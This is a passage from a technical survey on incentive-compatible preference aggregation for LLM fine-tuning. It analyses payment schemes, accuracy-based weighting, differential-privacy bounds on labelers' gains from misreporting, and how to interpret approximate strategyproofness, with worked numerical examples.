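Even a lone labeler pays, because the penalty still applies. If the labeler prefers A to B by 1 and the reference model produces them equally often, the payment equals the penalty, so a truthful report costs 0.11 and leaves a utility of 0.62. Reporting a gap of 3 makes the model produce A 95% of the time but costs 0.50, which leaves 0.45. Without payments, this labeler would gain by exaggerating to offset the penalty.

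The method needs a training objective that is a sum over participants. Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. A small example shows that no other payments would work for that rule. Suppose the second labeler values $a$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0.375. The rule chooses $a$ if the first labeler reports values of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, but it chooses $b$ if the first labeler reports 0.1 and 0.2. A first labeler who truly has the higher values would gain 0.25 from the switch to $b$, so the charge for reporting the lower values must be at least 0.25 more. But a first labeler who truly has the lower values would lose only 0.1 from a switch to $a$, so the charge can be at most 0.1 more.

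*Cyclic monotonicity*, a condition due to Rochet (1987), identifies the training rules for which suitable payments exist. It requires that, around any loop of possible types, the amounts by which each type prefers its own outcome to the previous type's outcome add up to at least zero. In the MaxMin example, the total is −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, so the condition fails. Sun and colleagues warn that the condition is hard to check for a general training rule.

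### How much the payments can vary

A provider might want to charge raters less, or pay them. Sun and colleagues show that the options are limited. A training rule satisfies *payment equivalence* if any two payment rules that make it strategyproof differ, for each group, only by an amount that depends on the other groups' reports and the initial model. Under such a rule, the provider can add a fee or subsidy of this kind, but can't change how a group's payment responds to its own report while keeping the rule strategyproof.

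The reason is that when two sets of rewards differ slightly, a group with either set must not gain by reporting the other, so the difference between the payments for the two reports must lie in a narrow range. If small changes in reports cause only small changes in the policy, connecting two reports through many small steps determines the difference in their payments exactly.

Group sizes complicate this because they are whole numbers and can't vary continuously. Sun and colleagues connect different sizes through a group that values every output equally, since that group's size has no effect on the policy. They prove in Theorem 4.9 that payment equivalence holds for any continuous training rule that has a suitable connecting report and for which some payments make truth-telling optimal. Corollary 4.10 applies this to every continuous rule that maximizes total value minus a penalty, including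 rules with the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

Theorem 4.11 adds two conditions that a provider might want. If payments must never be negative, every group must pay at least the affine maximizer amount, because an indifferent group pays zero under that rule and any subsidy would make its payment negative. If truthful groups must never end up with negative utility, the provider can't always add a fee. Suppose the reference model produces an output 1% of the time, one group values only that output, and all the others want the alternative. The first group gets at most 0.01 from the trained model, so any fee above 0.01 would leave it worse off than with no model.

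Raters normally expect to be paid, and payment equivalence offers a way to do that. If each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, a truthful rater never owes more than 1, so a flat wage worth 1 covers the charge. Truth-telling remains dominant as long as the wage doesn't depend on the rater's own answers. But take-home pay would still vary with how much those answers reduce the others' rewards, and a rater might reasonably object to earning less for an honest opinion. Payments seem more natural in Sun and colleagues' setting, where the groups divide the cost of a shared training service, although the payments need not add up to that cost.

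### Errors in rewards and training

The proof assumes that the provider knows the reported rewards exactly and finds the best policy for them. Theorem 4.12 relaxes the first assumption and gives the earlier bound for noisy rewards. If noise never changes any reward by more than η, a group that misreports its reward model gains at most $\varepsilon_i = 2w_i\eta$ on average over the noise.

The bound comes from errors in the truthful group's rewards, which may lead the provider to choose a policy that falls short of the best one for that group's true rewards. The errors can make the chosen policy look better by up to $w_i\eta$ and the best one look worse by the same amount, so the shortfall is at most $2w_i\eta$. No misreport can do better than the best policy. Errors in the other groups' rewards don't matter, because the original proof already allows those groups to report anything.

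However, η must bound the error on every output, including outputs that nobody compared. If a group's reward model is accurate on common requests but wrong by 0.4 on one rare output, the theorem allows a gain of 0.8 per member. The error is also hard to measure because the provider never sees the true rewards.

Theorem 4.12 doesn't cover imperfect training, but the original proof gives a similar bound. If training on truthful reports falls short of the maximum by at most κ, a truthful group loses at most κ compared with the best possible result, so it can gain at most κ by misreporting. This bound is useful when there are few groups. If four single-member groups have a best penalized total of 2.8 and training achieves 99% of it, κ is 0.028. With a thousand labelers and a best total of 700, κ at the same 99% is 7, which is useless when each labeler's reward lies between 0 and 1.

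Computing the payments is also expensive, because the provider needs $\pi_{-i}$ for every group. With four departments, that means four extra training runs, and with thousands of raters it is out of the question. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The provider can save intermediate versions of the model during the main training run and use the version with the highest $\mathrm{ASW}_{-i}$ in place of $\pi_{-i}$. This needs no extra training, but the group's own report affects which versions exist, so the strategyproofness proof no longer holds. Sun and colleagues argue that the dependence is too complex to exploit in practice.
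- The provider can train without the group but stop early. Truth-telling stays dominant because the group's report doesn't affect this run, but some payments may become negative.

The second shortcut seems better for a provider who wants a guarantee. It still needs a separate run for each group, and it doesn't correct errors in the main training run.

### Pricing single replies

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids extra training by applying payments to single replies. In its setting, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. For example, when a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, a company that offers lessons and another that sells instruments both want to be mentioned.

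Each advertiser reports a reward function or supplies its own language model, from which the platform can infer one. The platform generates several candidate replies and calculates every advertiser's reward for each. It then picks a reply at random, favouring those with a high total reward and those that the reference model would be likely to produce. The reference model represents the user's interests, since users don't report anything.

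Soumalias and colleagues reject standard VCG because finding the best policy over all possible replies is infeasible, and a suboptimal choice can break strategyproofness. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, instead finds the exact best policy over a much smaller set of candidate replies. They prove that, for any given set of candidates, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy on average over the random choice of reply. The number of candidates affects only how close the result is to the ideal policy.

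MOSAIC is more closely related to VCG than this contrast suggests. Soumalias and colleagues charge each advertiser an extra amount so that an advertiser with no interest in any candidate reply has zero utility. A short calculation then shows that the expected payment equals the affine maximizer payment for a system that can produce only the candidate replies. The platform can calculate this payment from the rewards it already has. In tests with Llama-2 7B and two advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal policy, and Soumalias and colleagues estimate that the method needs about as much computation as five ordinary queries.

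The guarantee covers misreported rewards but not attempts to influence the candidate replies. The reference model rarely mentions specific brands, so the version that works well adds a short description from each advertiser to the prompt that generates the replies. An advertiser could word its description to get more favourable candidates. Soumalias and colleagues want the descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, which limits the problem, but the theorem still doesn't cover it.

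*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting closer to ordinary rating. Each labeler gives every candidate answer a probability that shows how much they like it. Labelers want the combined opinion to be close to their own, and the mechanism attaches a cost to feedback so that truthful reporting is optimal.

This approach assumes that a labeler who gives A a probability of 0.6 is happiest when the combined probability is also 0.6. But under the utility that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a labeler who prefers A even slightly wants the policy to produce it every time. So a payment that makes the first labeler truthful may not work for the second.

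Even Park and colleagues' labelers must be charged for truth-telling to be optimal. Suppose two labelers give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the platform takes the mean, 0.4. The first can move the mean to 0.6 by reporting 1. If each labeler's loss is the squared distance between the mean and their own opinion, the first labeler's VCG charge would be 0.04 for the truthful report and 0.16 for the lie. Adding the labeler's own loss gives a total of 0.08 for the truthful report and 0.16 for the lie.

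| | Sun and colleagues | Soumalias and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Reward model and group size | Reward function or language model | Probabilities for candidate answers |
| Who pays | Groups sharing a model | Advertisers | Labelers, through a cost on feedback |
| What they want | High reward from the trained model | High reward from the reply | A combined opinion close to their own |
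| Truthfulness | Exact, or approximate if rewards contain errors | Exact on average over the choice of reply | Exact |

### Measuring preferences in money

All three designs subtract a payment from a measure of satisfaction, so both must be in the same units. If the exchange rate is wrong, truth-telling may stop being optimal. In the first example, suppose a unit of reward is worth three units of money to the first labeler, but the rule assumes it is worth one. Output $a$ is then worth 1.5 to this labeler and $b$ is worth 2.25. Lying to get $b$ requires a payment of 0.5 and leaves 1.75, which is 0.25 more than the labeler gets by telling the truth. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a group in this position would gain by tripling its reported size.

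The designer could let participants report values in money instead. This restores strategyproofness, but $b$ now wins by a total of 2.25 to 2 because the first labeler is willing to pay more. This is the intended result for advertisers, and Soumalias and colleagues recommend their mechanism only where charging money is reasonable. The result is harder to defend for hospitals with unequal budgets or for raters judging political answers, because wealthier participants would get more influence over the model.

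Preference comparisons don't reveal how much a person would pay for the answers they prefer. Someone may consistently prefer short answers and still be unwilling to pay anything for them. Sun and colleagues leave training with only comparisons, and no reported reward models, to future work.

### Earning influence through accuracy

Some platforms can reward truthful feedback with influence instead of money. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan say they are the first to study strategic feedback in training over many rounds. Their 2026 paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, applies the idea to workers who report on traffic or radio signals. They argue that paying mobile users for each query would be costly to implement, and that existing payment schemes mostly ignore repeated interaction.

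All workers start with the same weight. In each round, they see a question with two possible answers, such as whether a road is congested or clear, and each worker reports a probability that the first answer is right. The platform trains the model on a weighted average of the reports. It later checks which answer was true and adjusts the workers' weights according to their accuracy.

Hao and Duan say that workers misreport to gain influence or higher pay. They point to weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to increase their influence on a combined forecast, and to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks.

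Weights encourage honesty only if the platform measures accuracy in a way that rewards it. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion and wants the highest expected weight in the next round. If the weight falls in proportion to the squared error, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.21 and a report of 1 has 0.30, so the worker does better by being honest. If it falls in proportion to the absolute error, the honest report has an expected error of 0.42 and a report of 1 has 0.30, so the worker does better by exaggerating.

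Hao and Duan model the workers and the platform as playing a dynamic Bayesian game, in which workers are uncertain about one another's beliefs. They prove that their mechanism ensures truthful feedback in this game and that its *regret* after $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. Regret here means the accumulated loss compared with following the most accurate worker from the start, not the gain from misreporting. At this rate, the average loss per round falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds rises from 100 to 10,000. A second version, for platforms that hear from only one worker per round, has the same growth rate.

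The median does worse in this setting, even though it is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Suppose one worker is always right and two others guess at random between two answers. The median is wrong whenever both guessers are wrong, which happens in a quarter of rounds, however long the process continues. Weighting workers by their accuracy can shift influence to the reliable one.

But the platform has to find out which answer was right. For traffic, Hao and Duan suggest using data from nearly 40,000 road sensors in California, which arrive too late to replace the workers' reports but in time to update their weights. They prove that the mechanism tolerates limited error in this check. A question about which of two essays is better has no answer that can be checked this way. If the platform used the majority opinion instead, a labeler who preferred the first essay but expected most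 others to prefer the second would gain weight by choosing the second.

The guarantee also depends on workers wanting influence for its own sake. A resident who wants less traffic on their street could report honestly about every other road, build up a high weight, and then falsely claim that their own street is congested. If only one question in a hundred is about that street, the resident loses little weight by lying, and in the last round they have no future influence to lose.

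## Bounding the gain by limiting each labeler's influence

Payments and earned weight change what a labeler gets in return for a report. A designer who can't use either can limit how far any one report moves the policy, because a labeler who can barely change the outcome has little to gain by lying. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) made this idea precise with a condition borrowed from research on publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person's data.

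### From privacy to a bound on the gain

A rule is *differentially private* at level τ if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most $e^{\tau}$. Privacy researchers usually write ε for this level, but it is a different quantity from the ε in ε-strategyproofness.

Suppose a labeler's true rewards $r(y)$ lie between 0 and 1. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ after a truthful report and $q(y)$ its probability after a lie. Since $q(y) \le e^{\tau}p(y)$ for every output,

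$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;\le\; e^{\tau}\sum_y p(y)\,r(y).$$

Lying therefore gives the labeler at most $e^{\tau}$ times the utility of reporting truthfully. That utility is at most 1, so the gain is at most $e^{\tau}-1$. At τ = 0.1 this bound is 0.105. At τ = 1 it is 1.72, which guarantees nothing because no labeler can gain more than 1.

The proof assumes only that rewards lie in a known range, so it covers labelers whose rewards are not a weighted sum of the developer's features and labelers who choose each answer deliberately. McSherry and Talwar point out that it also covers coalitions, which the definition of strategyproofness leaves out. If $c$ labelers change their reports together, the factor is at most $e^{c\tau}$, and the same holds for one person with $c$ accounts. At τ = 0.1, a person with three accounts can gain at most 0.35, but with seven accounts the bound exceeds 1.

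### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar also introduced the *exponential mechanism*, a general-purpose private rule. It adds up the reported rewards for each output $y$ to get a total $S(y)$, then draws an output at random with probability proportional to $e^{cS(y)}$, where the designer chooses the weight $c$.

With 1,000 labelers whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, 100 outputs, and a weight of $c = 0.05$, an output whose total reward $S(y)$ is 100 points higher than another's is about 148 times as likely to be chosen. One labeler can move each total by at most 1, which changes $e^{cS(y)}$ by a factor of at most $e^{0.05}$. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can change them by another factor of up to $e^{0.05}$. The rule is therefore private at level 0.1, and no labeler can gain more than 0.105 by lying.

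The random draw reduces welfare somewhat. The mechanism's probabilities maximize the expected total plus $1/c$ times the *entropy*, a measure of randomness that runs from zero when one outcome is certain to $\ln 100$ when 100 outcomes are equally likely. This sum is at least as high for the mechanism as for always producing the best output, which has zero entropy, so the mechanism's expected total is at most $\ln(100)/0.05 = 92$ points below the best. With 1,000 labelers, average welfare is therefore at most 0.092 below the best. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) prove a looser bound, which is 0.34 for these numbers.

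A larger weight reduces the possible loss and raises the possible gain. With $k$ labelers and $m$ outputs, the product of the two bounds is about $2\ln m/k$ when the weight is small, compared with $2m/k$ for the earlier rule that added a uniformly random number to each total. With 10,000 labelers and 20 outputs, the earlier rule kept the loss below 0.1 with an ε of 0.04, while the exponential mechanism does so with an ε of 0.006. Its guarantee is still weak for five departments choosing among 20 outputs, because keeping the loss below 0.2 takes a weight of 3, and the bound on the gain is then $e^6-1$.

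### Training with a penalty as a private rule

The best policy in preference training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty already has almost the same form. It is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, observe that the reference model is the only difference between the two formulas, and they prove that the privacy guarantee holds for any reference model. They do not discuss strategic labelers, but McSherry and Talwar's argument turns this guarantee into a bound on the gain from lying in a few lines.

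Fix one input. Each of $k$ labelers reports a reward for every output, and the developer clips these rewards to the range from 0 to $R$ and averages them. If $\tilde r_i$ is labeler $i$'s clipped report, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{k\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde r_i(y)\right).$$

One labeler can change the exponent by at most $R/(k\lambda)$. Allowing for the rescaling, the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most $e^{2R/(k\lambda)}$. If the labeler's true rewards also lie between 0 and $R$, then

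$$\text{gain} \;\le\; R\left(e^{2R/(k\lambda)}-1\right).$$

This holds for each input, so it also holds on average over inputs.

For truthful reports of exact rewards, a more specific argument gives a much smaller bound. Let $u$ be the labeler's true rewards and $v$ a false report, and suppose the report shifts gradually from $u$ to $v$. At each point the labeler's expected true reward changes at the rate

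$$\frac{1}{k\lambda}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)-\mathrm{Var}(u)\big),$$

where the covariance and variance are taken over the outputs that the policy currently produces. A quantity between 0 and $R$ has a standard deviation of at most $R/2$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $u$, the bracket is therefore at most $sR/2-s^2$, which is never more than $R^2/16$. The gain is at most $R^2/(16k\lambda)$. A labeler comes close to it when the policy is about equally likely to produce either of two outputs, the labeler values them at 0.75 and 0.25, and reports 1 and 0.

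With $R = 1$ and λ = 0.1, the two bounds are:

| Labelers | Bound from privacy | Bound for exact reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.6 (no guarantee) | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

So although training with this penalty is not exactly strategyproof, its ε can be small, even for a handful of departments.

The pull towards the reference model lowers welfare. By the same reasoning as for the exponential mechanism, average welfare is at most $\lambda\ln(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$ below the best, where $y^*$ is the best output. If the reference model produces that output 1% of the time and λ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.46. Adding labelers lowers ε without changing this bound, so a developer with many labelers can use a weaker penalty for the same ε.

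### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation works only if the training objective averages the rewards. Sun and colleagues analyse an objective that adds up the groups' rewards and leaves the strength of the penalty fixed, so $k$ drops out of the exponent. The actual gain, and not only the bound, can then stay the same as labelers are added. Suppose λ is 0.1, the reference model produces A and B equally often, and the other labelers' totals put B ahead by 0.75. If a labeler values A at 0.75 and B at 0.25, the trained model produces A 7.6% of the time when the labeler reports those values truthfully and 92.4% of the time when the labeler reports 1 and 0. The labeler gains 0.42 by misreporting, however many other labelers there are. To prevent this, the developer would have to strengthen the penalty in proportion to the number of labelers, which is equivalent to averaging the rewards.

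Averaging over 100 labelers gives little protection against exaggeration without clipping or a normalization like the one Sun and colleagues require. If the other 99 are evenly balanced between A and B and λ is 0.1, a labeler who truthfully reports a gap of 1 in favor of A gets A 52.5% of the time. If the same labeler reports a gap of 100, they get A more than 99.9% of the time.

Training also has to find the best policy, or come very close. Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that if the trained policy's log-probability for every output is within ζ of the best policy's, the privacy level rises by 2ζ. With 1,000 labelers and λ = 0.1, a ζ of 0.1 raises the bound on the gain from 0.02 to 0.25, and recruiting more labelers would not bring it below 0.22. A developer can't check the log-probability of every possible reply. Checking the training objective is easier but gives a weaker guarantee. At λ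 = 0.1, a policy that falls only 0.002 short of the maximum objective may still give some set of outputs a probability ten percentage points away from what the best policy would give. An error of that size doesn't harm incentives if it stays the same whatever labelers report, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

The incentive bound stays the same however many replies the model gives, although the privacy guarantee behind it weakens. Zhang, Shi and colleagues' guarantee covers a single reply. Each further reply may reveal a little more about a labeler, so $T$ replies are private only at level $T\tau$. The incentive bound doesn't grow in this way because it applies to a labeler's utility, which is the average reward per reply.

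### Fitting the rewards to comparisons

Labelers usually answer comparisons instead of stating rewards. The developer could fit a separate reward function to each labeler's answers, clip each function and average the results. A labeler's answers then affect only that labeler's own clipped rewards, so the privacy bound holds unchanged, however noisy the fit is. Noise does lower welfare, because the developer is averaging inaccurate rewards. The smaller bound no longer applies, because it assumes truthful labelers convey their rewards exactly.

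If the developer pools all the answers and fits one reward function, as is more common, the bound gets considerably worse. Zhang, Shi and colleagues analyse this case for rewards that are linear in $d$ features, with a reward parameter of length at most $B$. Suppose there are $n$ comparisons, and let $C$ be a coverage coefficient that is larger when the comparisons cover some directions of the feature space poorly. Changing one answer then alters the policy by a privacy level of at most

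$$\left(2+2e^{2B}\right)\frac{C\,d}{n\lambda}.$$

If each of $k$ labelers supplies $n/k$ answers, each can change all of their own answers, so $k$ replaces $n$ in this formula. With ten features, $C = 1$, $λ = 0.1$ and $B = 0.5$, so that rewards span a range of 1, the level is about $744/k$. The developer then needs about 37,000 labelers to get the guarantee that 1,000 would give with directly reported rewards. The factor $e^{2B}$ appears because the likelihood is flatter where answers are nearly certain, so a single answer can move the fit further. At $B = 2$ the level is 15 times higher.

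A developer can also add noise on purpose. Much of the work on private preference training protects single answers, as *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) does by randomly flipping them. To limit incentives to misreport, the protection should cover all of a labeler's answers, because a strategic labeler can change every one. If each answer is private at level 0.1, a labeler's 50 answers together are private only at level 5. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of a labeler's answers together. They find that random flipping works poorly for this. By their formula, a level of 0.1 for 50 answers would leave each recorded answer correct only 50.05% of the time.

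Zhang, Lei and colleagues' algorithm averages the training signal from each labeler's answers, drops labelers whose signal is far from the rest, and adds noise to the total. They tested it on summarization, with 1,800 labelers giving 50 answers each. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries to those it wrote before preference training 39% of the time at a privacy level of 3 and 63% at a level of 8. Level 3 therefore made the model worse, and the bound on a labeler's gain at that level is still 19 times the whole range of rewards, so it doesn't usefully limit the incentive to misreport. They also prove a lower limit on the error of any such algorithm. The part of that limit due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of labelers times the privacy level, so moving from level 3 to 0.1 without increasing it would take 30 times as many labelers, or 54,000.

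Adding noise to the reward fitting has one advantage over relying on the penalty. Any policy that the developer trains on a private reward function has the same guarantee as that function, even if training falls well short of the best policy.

### When every report is nearly optimal

The main objection to this approach is that the bound also limits how much a labeler can lose by lying. With 1,000 labelers, exact reports and λ = 0.1, someone who reports the exact reverse of their preferences loses at most 0.005. Nissim and colleagues conclude that truth-telling may have no intrinsic advantage in McSherry and Talwar's mechanisms, because all strategies are approximately dominant.

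Lying can even be the dominant strategy. In Nissim and colleagues' example, a seller of a digital product uses the exponential mechanism to choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 1, favouring whichever would bring in more revenue. Each buyer values the product at slightly more than one of these prices. Claiming the lower value makes the lower price a little more likely, so it is always a buyer's best choice. If all the buyers have the higher value, they all claim the lower one, and the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and earns half of what was possible.

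Preference training can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 600 labelers value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45, while 400 value A at 0 and B at 1. With averaged rewards, λ = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both equally often, truthful reports lead the policy to produce B 97% of the time, for an average welfare of 0.66. If the 600 all report 1 for A and 0 for B, the policy produces A 88% of the time and average welfare falls to 0.37. None of them gains more than 0.0003 from their own exaggeration. A small ε therefore doesn't prevent a large loss of welfare when hundreds of labelers exaggerate, even though it limits what each one gains.

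It is plausible that hardly anyone who finds honest answers easiest to give would lie to gain 0.0003. But an exaggerated answer is no harder to give than a moderate one, and a labeler who clicks at random to save time loses almost nothing.

### Making lies costly

Payments can make truthful reporting a labeler's best strategy. *Privacy as a Desideratum* (Roth, 2014) uses them to make the exponential mechanism truthful, and the affine maximizer payment does the same for penalized training.

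Nissim and colleagues found a way to make truth-telling strictly better than lying without using money, for settings in which each person makes a choice of their own after the designer has acted. For example, a city decides where to build schools, and each family then picks one. With high probability, the city uses the exponential mechanism to choose the sites and lets families pick freely. With a small probability $q$, it chooses the sites at random, regardless of the reports, and assigns each family to the school nearest its reported address. In that second case, a false address can't improve the sites and may send the child to a more distant school. Truth-telling is strictly better if the expected loss from this outweighs the most that a lie could gain in the first case. Because the possible gain shrinks as the population grows, $q$ can shrink too. For a fixed set of possible outcomes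 and types, the total loss falls at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ for $n$ people.

To apply this to preference training, suppose that a company's employees rate an assistant's three styles, and the company gives each employee a personal version based on their report. A choice between two styles wouldn't penalise exaggeration, because an employee who exaggerates still ranks the styles in the right order, so the choice has to involve chance. Say that every employee values their favourite style at 1, their least favourite at 0, and the middle one at either 0.6 or 0.9. The company can assign either the middle style every time, or a mixture of the favourite three times in four and the least favourite otherwise, which is worth 0.75. It should give the mixture to employees who report 0.6 and the middle style to those who report 0.9. An employee who misreports in either direction then loses 0.15.

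With 1,000 employees and λ = 0.1, an employee can gain at most 0.02 by lying in the ordinary case, so a $q$ of about 0.12 is enough to deter it. With 10,000 employees, a $q$ of 0.013 is enough. Finer distinctions between values would require a larger $q$, because an employee who tells a small lie loses little under any menu. When reports can vary continuously, Nissim and colleagues' solution for locating facilities rules out only lies above a certain size.

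They also considered occasionally using random dictatorship as a simpler penalty. A lie hurts the liar only if the designer draws them, so the expected loss is inversely proportional to the number of participants. In averaged preference training, the possible gain shrinks at about the same rate as labelers are added, so adding them would not allow a smaller $q$.

The personal version deters only people who care about the answers they receive. It doesn't deter a contractor who will never use the assistant, or a rater who wants to change the political slant of the answers other people see, because neither loses anything from being assigned the wrong style.

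## Choosing and reading ε

In the previous section, the bounds on a labeler's gain under penalized training ranged from 0.0006 with a thousand labelers to 53.6 with five. In their abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their median rule as "approximately strategyproof" without giving a figure. To judge whether labelers have a reason to lie, a developer needs a number, its unit, and something to compare it with.

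### What a gain of 0.1 means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference is the log-odds of preferring one output to another, so ε is also in log-odds. When one output's reward is higher by 0.1, a labeler picks it in 52.5% of comparisons, which is barely distinguishable from chance, and when it is higher by 1, the labeler picks it in 73.1%.

A labeler's utility is an average over inputs, so a gain of 0.1 could mean that every reply improves by 0.1, or that one reply in ten improves by 1 and the rest stay the same. This matters when a labeler cares about a narrow subject. Suppose one query in a thousand is about a certain company, and a labeler values a favourable answer to such a query at 1 more than a critical one. If a misreport changes all of these answers from critical to favourable, the labeler gains 0.001. On a system that answers a billion queries, that is a million changed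 replies. An ε of 0.001 seems negligible to someone who thinks about their own use of the assistant, but a campaign that wants to influence the answers other people see may value such a gain highly.

The size of ε also depends on the reward scale. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten and adjusts the choice model to match, nobody's behaviour changes, but ε becomes ten times larger. Even the Bradley–Terry unit depends on how consistently people answer. Suppose a rater with more time to read picks the better output 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%. The fitted reward difference doubles from 1 to 2, so the same change in the policy counts as twice the gain, although the rater may care no more about the result than before.

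Dividing ε by the range of possible utilities removes both problems, as long as all the rewards change in proportion. For example, an ε of 0.1 is 10% of a range of 1 but only 1% of a range of 10. Dividing by the range also makes results from different fields easier to compare. In Balkanski and Zhu's work on regression, ε is an average prediction error, which would be a number of coats for a clothing chain.

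The developer still has to decide whether to use a common range or each labeler's own range. Under the earlier rule, a lone labeler compares $a$ with $b$ 101 times and the policy produces the majority choice. If the labeler prefers $a$ by only 0.01, truthful answers produce the wrong majority 48% of the time. Always answering $a$ prevents this and gains the labeler 0.0048 in reward, which is 0.48% of a common range of 1 but 48% of the labeler's own range of 0.01.

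*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012), a survey of ways to relax the exact condition, points out an extreme form of this problem. If every participant's utilities run from 0 to 1, the worst-case gain is 1 for every rule without payments that isn't strategyproof. To see why when the rule involves no chance, suppose a lie changes the outcome to one the participant ranks higher. Some participant with that ranking values the new outcome, and everything above it, at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0, so the lie gains them almost 1. The measure therefore gives the same value for a rule with one rare flaw as for a rule that anyone can exploit. A common range, set in advance for all labelers, avoids this because it lets some labelers care less than others.

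One could also avoid reward units. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, objects that a limit on utility gains depends heavily on how one writes the utility function. He measures gains in goods instead. In his model of trade, a gain from misreporting is small if the person would have been at least as happy with the outcome of reporting truthfully plus a fixed extra amount of some good. In his model of voting with lotteries, it is small if the person would have been at least as happy with some lottery close to the one that truthful reporting produces.

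For preference training, the nearest equivalent is a change in how often the policy produces each output. A developer might promise that no labeler can gain more by lying than they would if the policy produced their favourite output one percentage point more often. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats labelers with weak preferences like those with strong ones, so the majority rule above scores 48 percentage points. Reward on a common scale is the better measure when lying takes real effort, because labelers who hardly care won't bother. When lying takes no effort, they may do it anyway, and percentage points show how far the policy could move.

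### The cost of lying

The usual argument for accepting a positive ε is that people won't lie when the gain is too small to be worth it. Schummer builds his theory on this premise and suggests three reasons it might hold. A person may have to pay for information about the others before they can find a profitable lie. Working out the lie may take effort even with that information. And a person may put a fixed value on honesty, so a small gain doesn't make up for the guilt.

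Lubin and Parkes also mention poor information and the cost of strategic behaviour as reasons to relax the exact condition. They add that few strategyproof rules are used in practice, while partly strategyproof ones, such as the uniform-price auctions in which the US Treasury sells its debt, are common. *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-unit Auctions* (Kothari, Suri and Parkes, 2003) applied the approximate condition to auctions of several units of an item. Lubin and Parkes describe a later version of that work as a study of the trade-off between running time, efficiency and strategyproofness.

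The theorems on strategyproof rules don't help a developer choose ε. Schummer shows that relaxing strategyproofness even slightly abruptly enlarges the set of possible rules. With two people and two goods, an efficient and exactly strategyproof rule must always give everything to the same person. Under the almost-strategyproof rules he describes, the other person usually gets less but occasionally receives a bundle they consider almost as good as everything. A rule with a tiny ε may therefore differ greatly from a strategyproof rule, and the developer has to choose ε by estimating how much people would need to gain for lying to be worthwhile.

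Some lies that would help a rater take more effort than others because they require knowledge and planning. In the earlier Borda count example, a rater whose true ranking was B, A, C, D got B chosen by putting A last. To find this lie, the rater had to know that A was B's main rival and that the developer would pool the answers, and most anonymous raters know neither.

A labeler can exaggerate without knowing anything about the other labelers, as Sun and colleagues showed for penalized training. When answering comparisons, the labeler only has to pick their preferred output every time.

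Guilt is unlikely to prevent exaggeration either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a truthful labeler picks the worse output 47.5% of the time when the reward difference is 0.1. A labeler who always picks the output they slightly prefer is misreporting by this definition, but no single answer is insincere, and most people would call that labeler honest. Schummer's argument therefore works reasonably well for lies that reverse a preference and poorly for those that exaggerate one. A developer could measure the largest gain from each kind of lie separately and rely on labelers' reluctance to lie only for reversals.

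### When someone else pays

An outsider may be willing to pay for the analysis needed to find a useful lie. If a campaign pays a consultant \$10,000 to analyse a learning rule and passes the resulting instructions to 1,000 raters, the analysis costs \$10 per rater. In the example of the billion queries, one misreport changes a million replies, so a company that values each favourable reply at one cent would recover the whole fee from that misreport.

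An outsider can also pay labelers to report preferences they don't have, and ε may not limit how much the outsider gains. In the earlier vote on caution, the median rule, which is exactly strategyproof, chose Omar's 4 over Ruth's 2 and Jan's 6. But an outsider who wants 6 can pay Omar to report 6, which moves the median to 6. Omar loses 2 and the outsider gains 2, so they can make a deal whenever the outsider would pay more for the change than Omar would need to accept it. The definition doesn't rule this out, because it compares Omar's reports only by his preferences.

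The bound from differential privacy covers this case because its proof works for any rewards in the known range, including an outsider's. At a privacy level of 0.1, an outsider with rewards between 0 and 1 gains at most 0.105 by controlling one labeler's report. Under such a rule, almost any report is nearly optimal for the labeler, so bribes are cheap, and an outsider with enough money could buy many reports.

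### Temptation and harm

ε limits what a labeler gains by lying, and the harm to others can be much larger. In the earlier example with five labelers, lowering η from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the liar's gain from 0.01 to 0.001 but leaves the loss to each of the others almost unchanged, at about 0.25.

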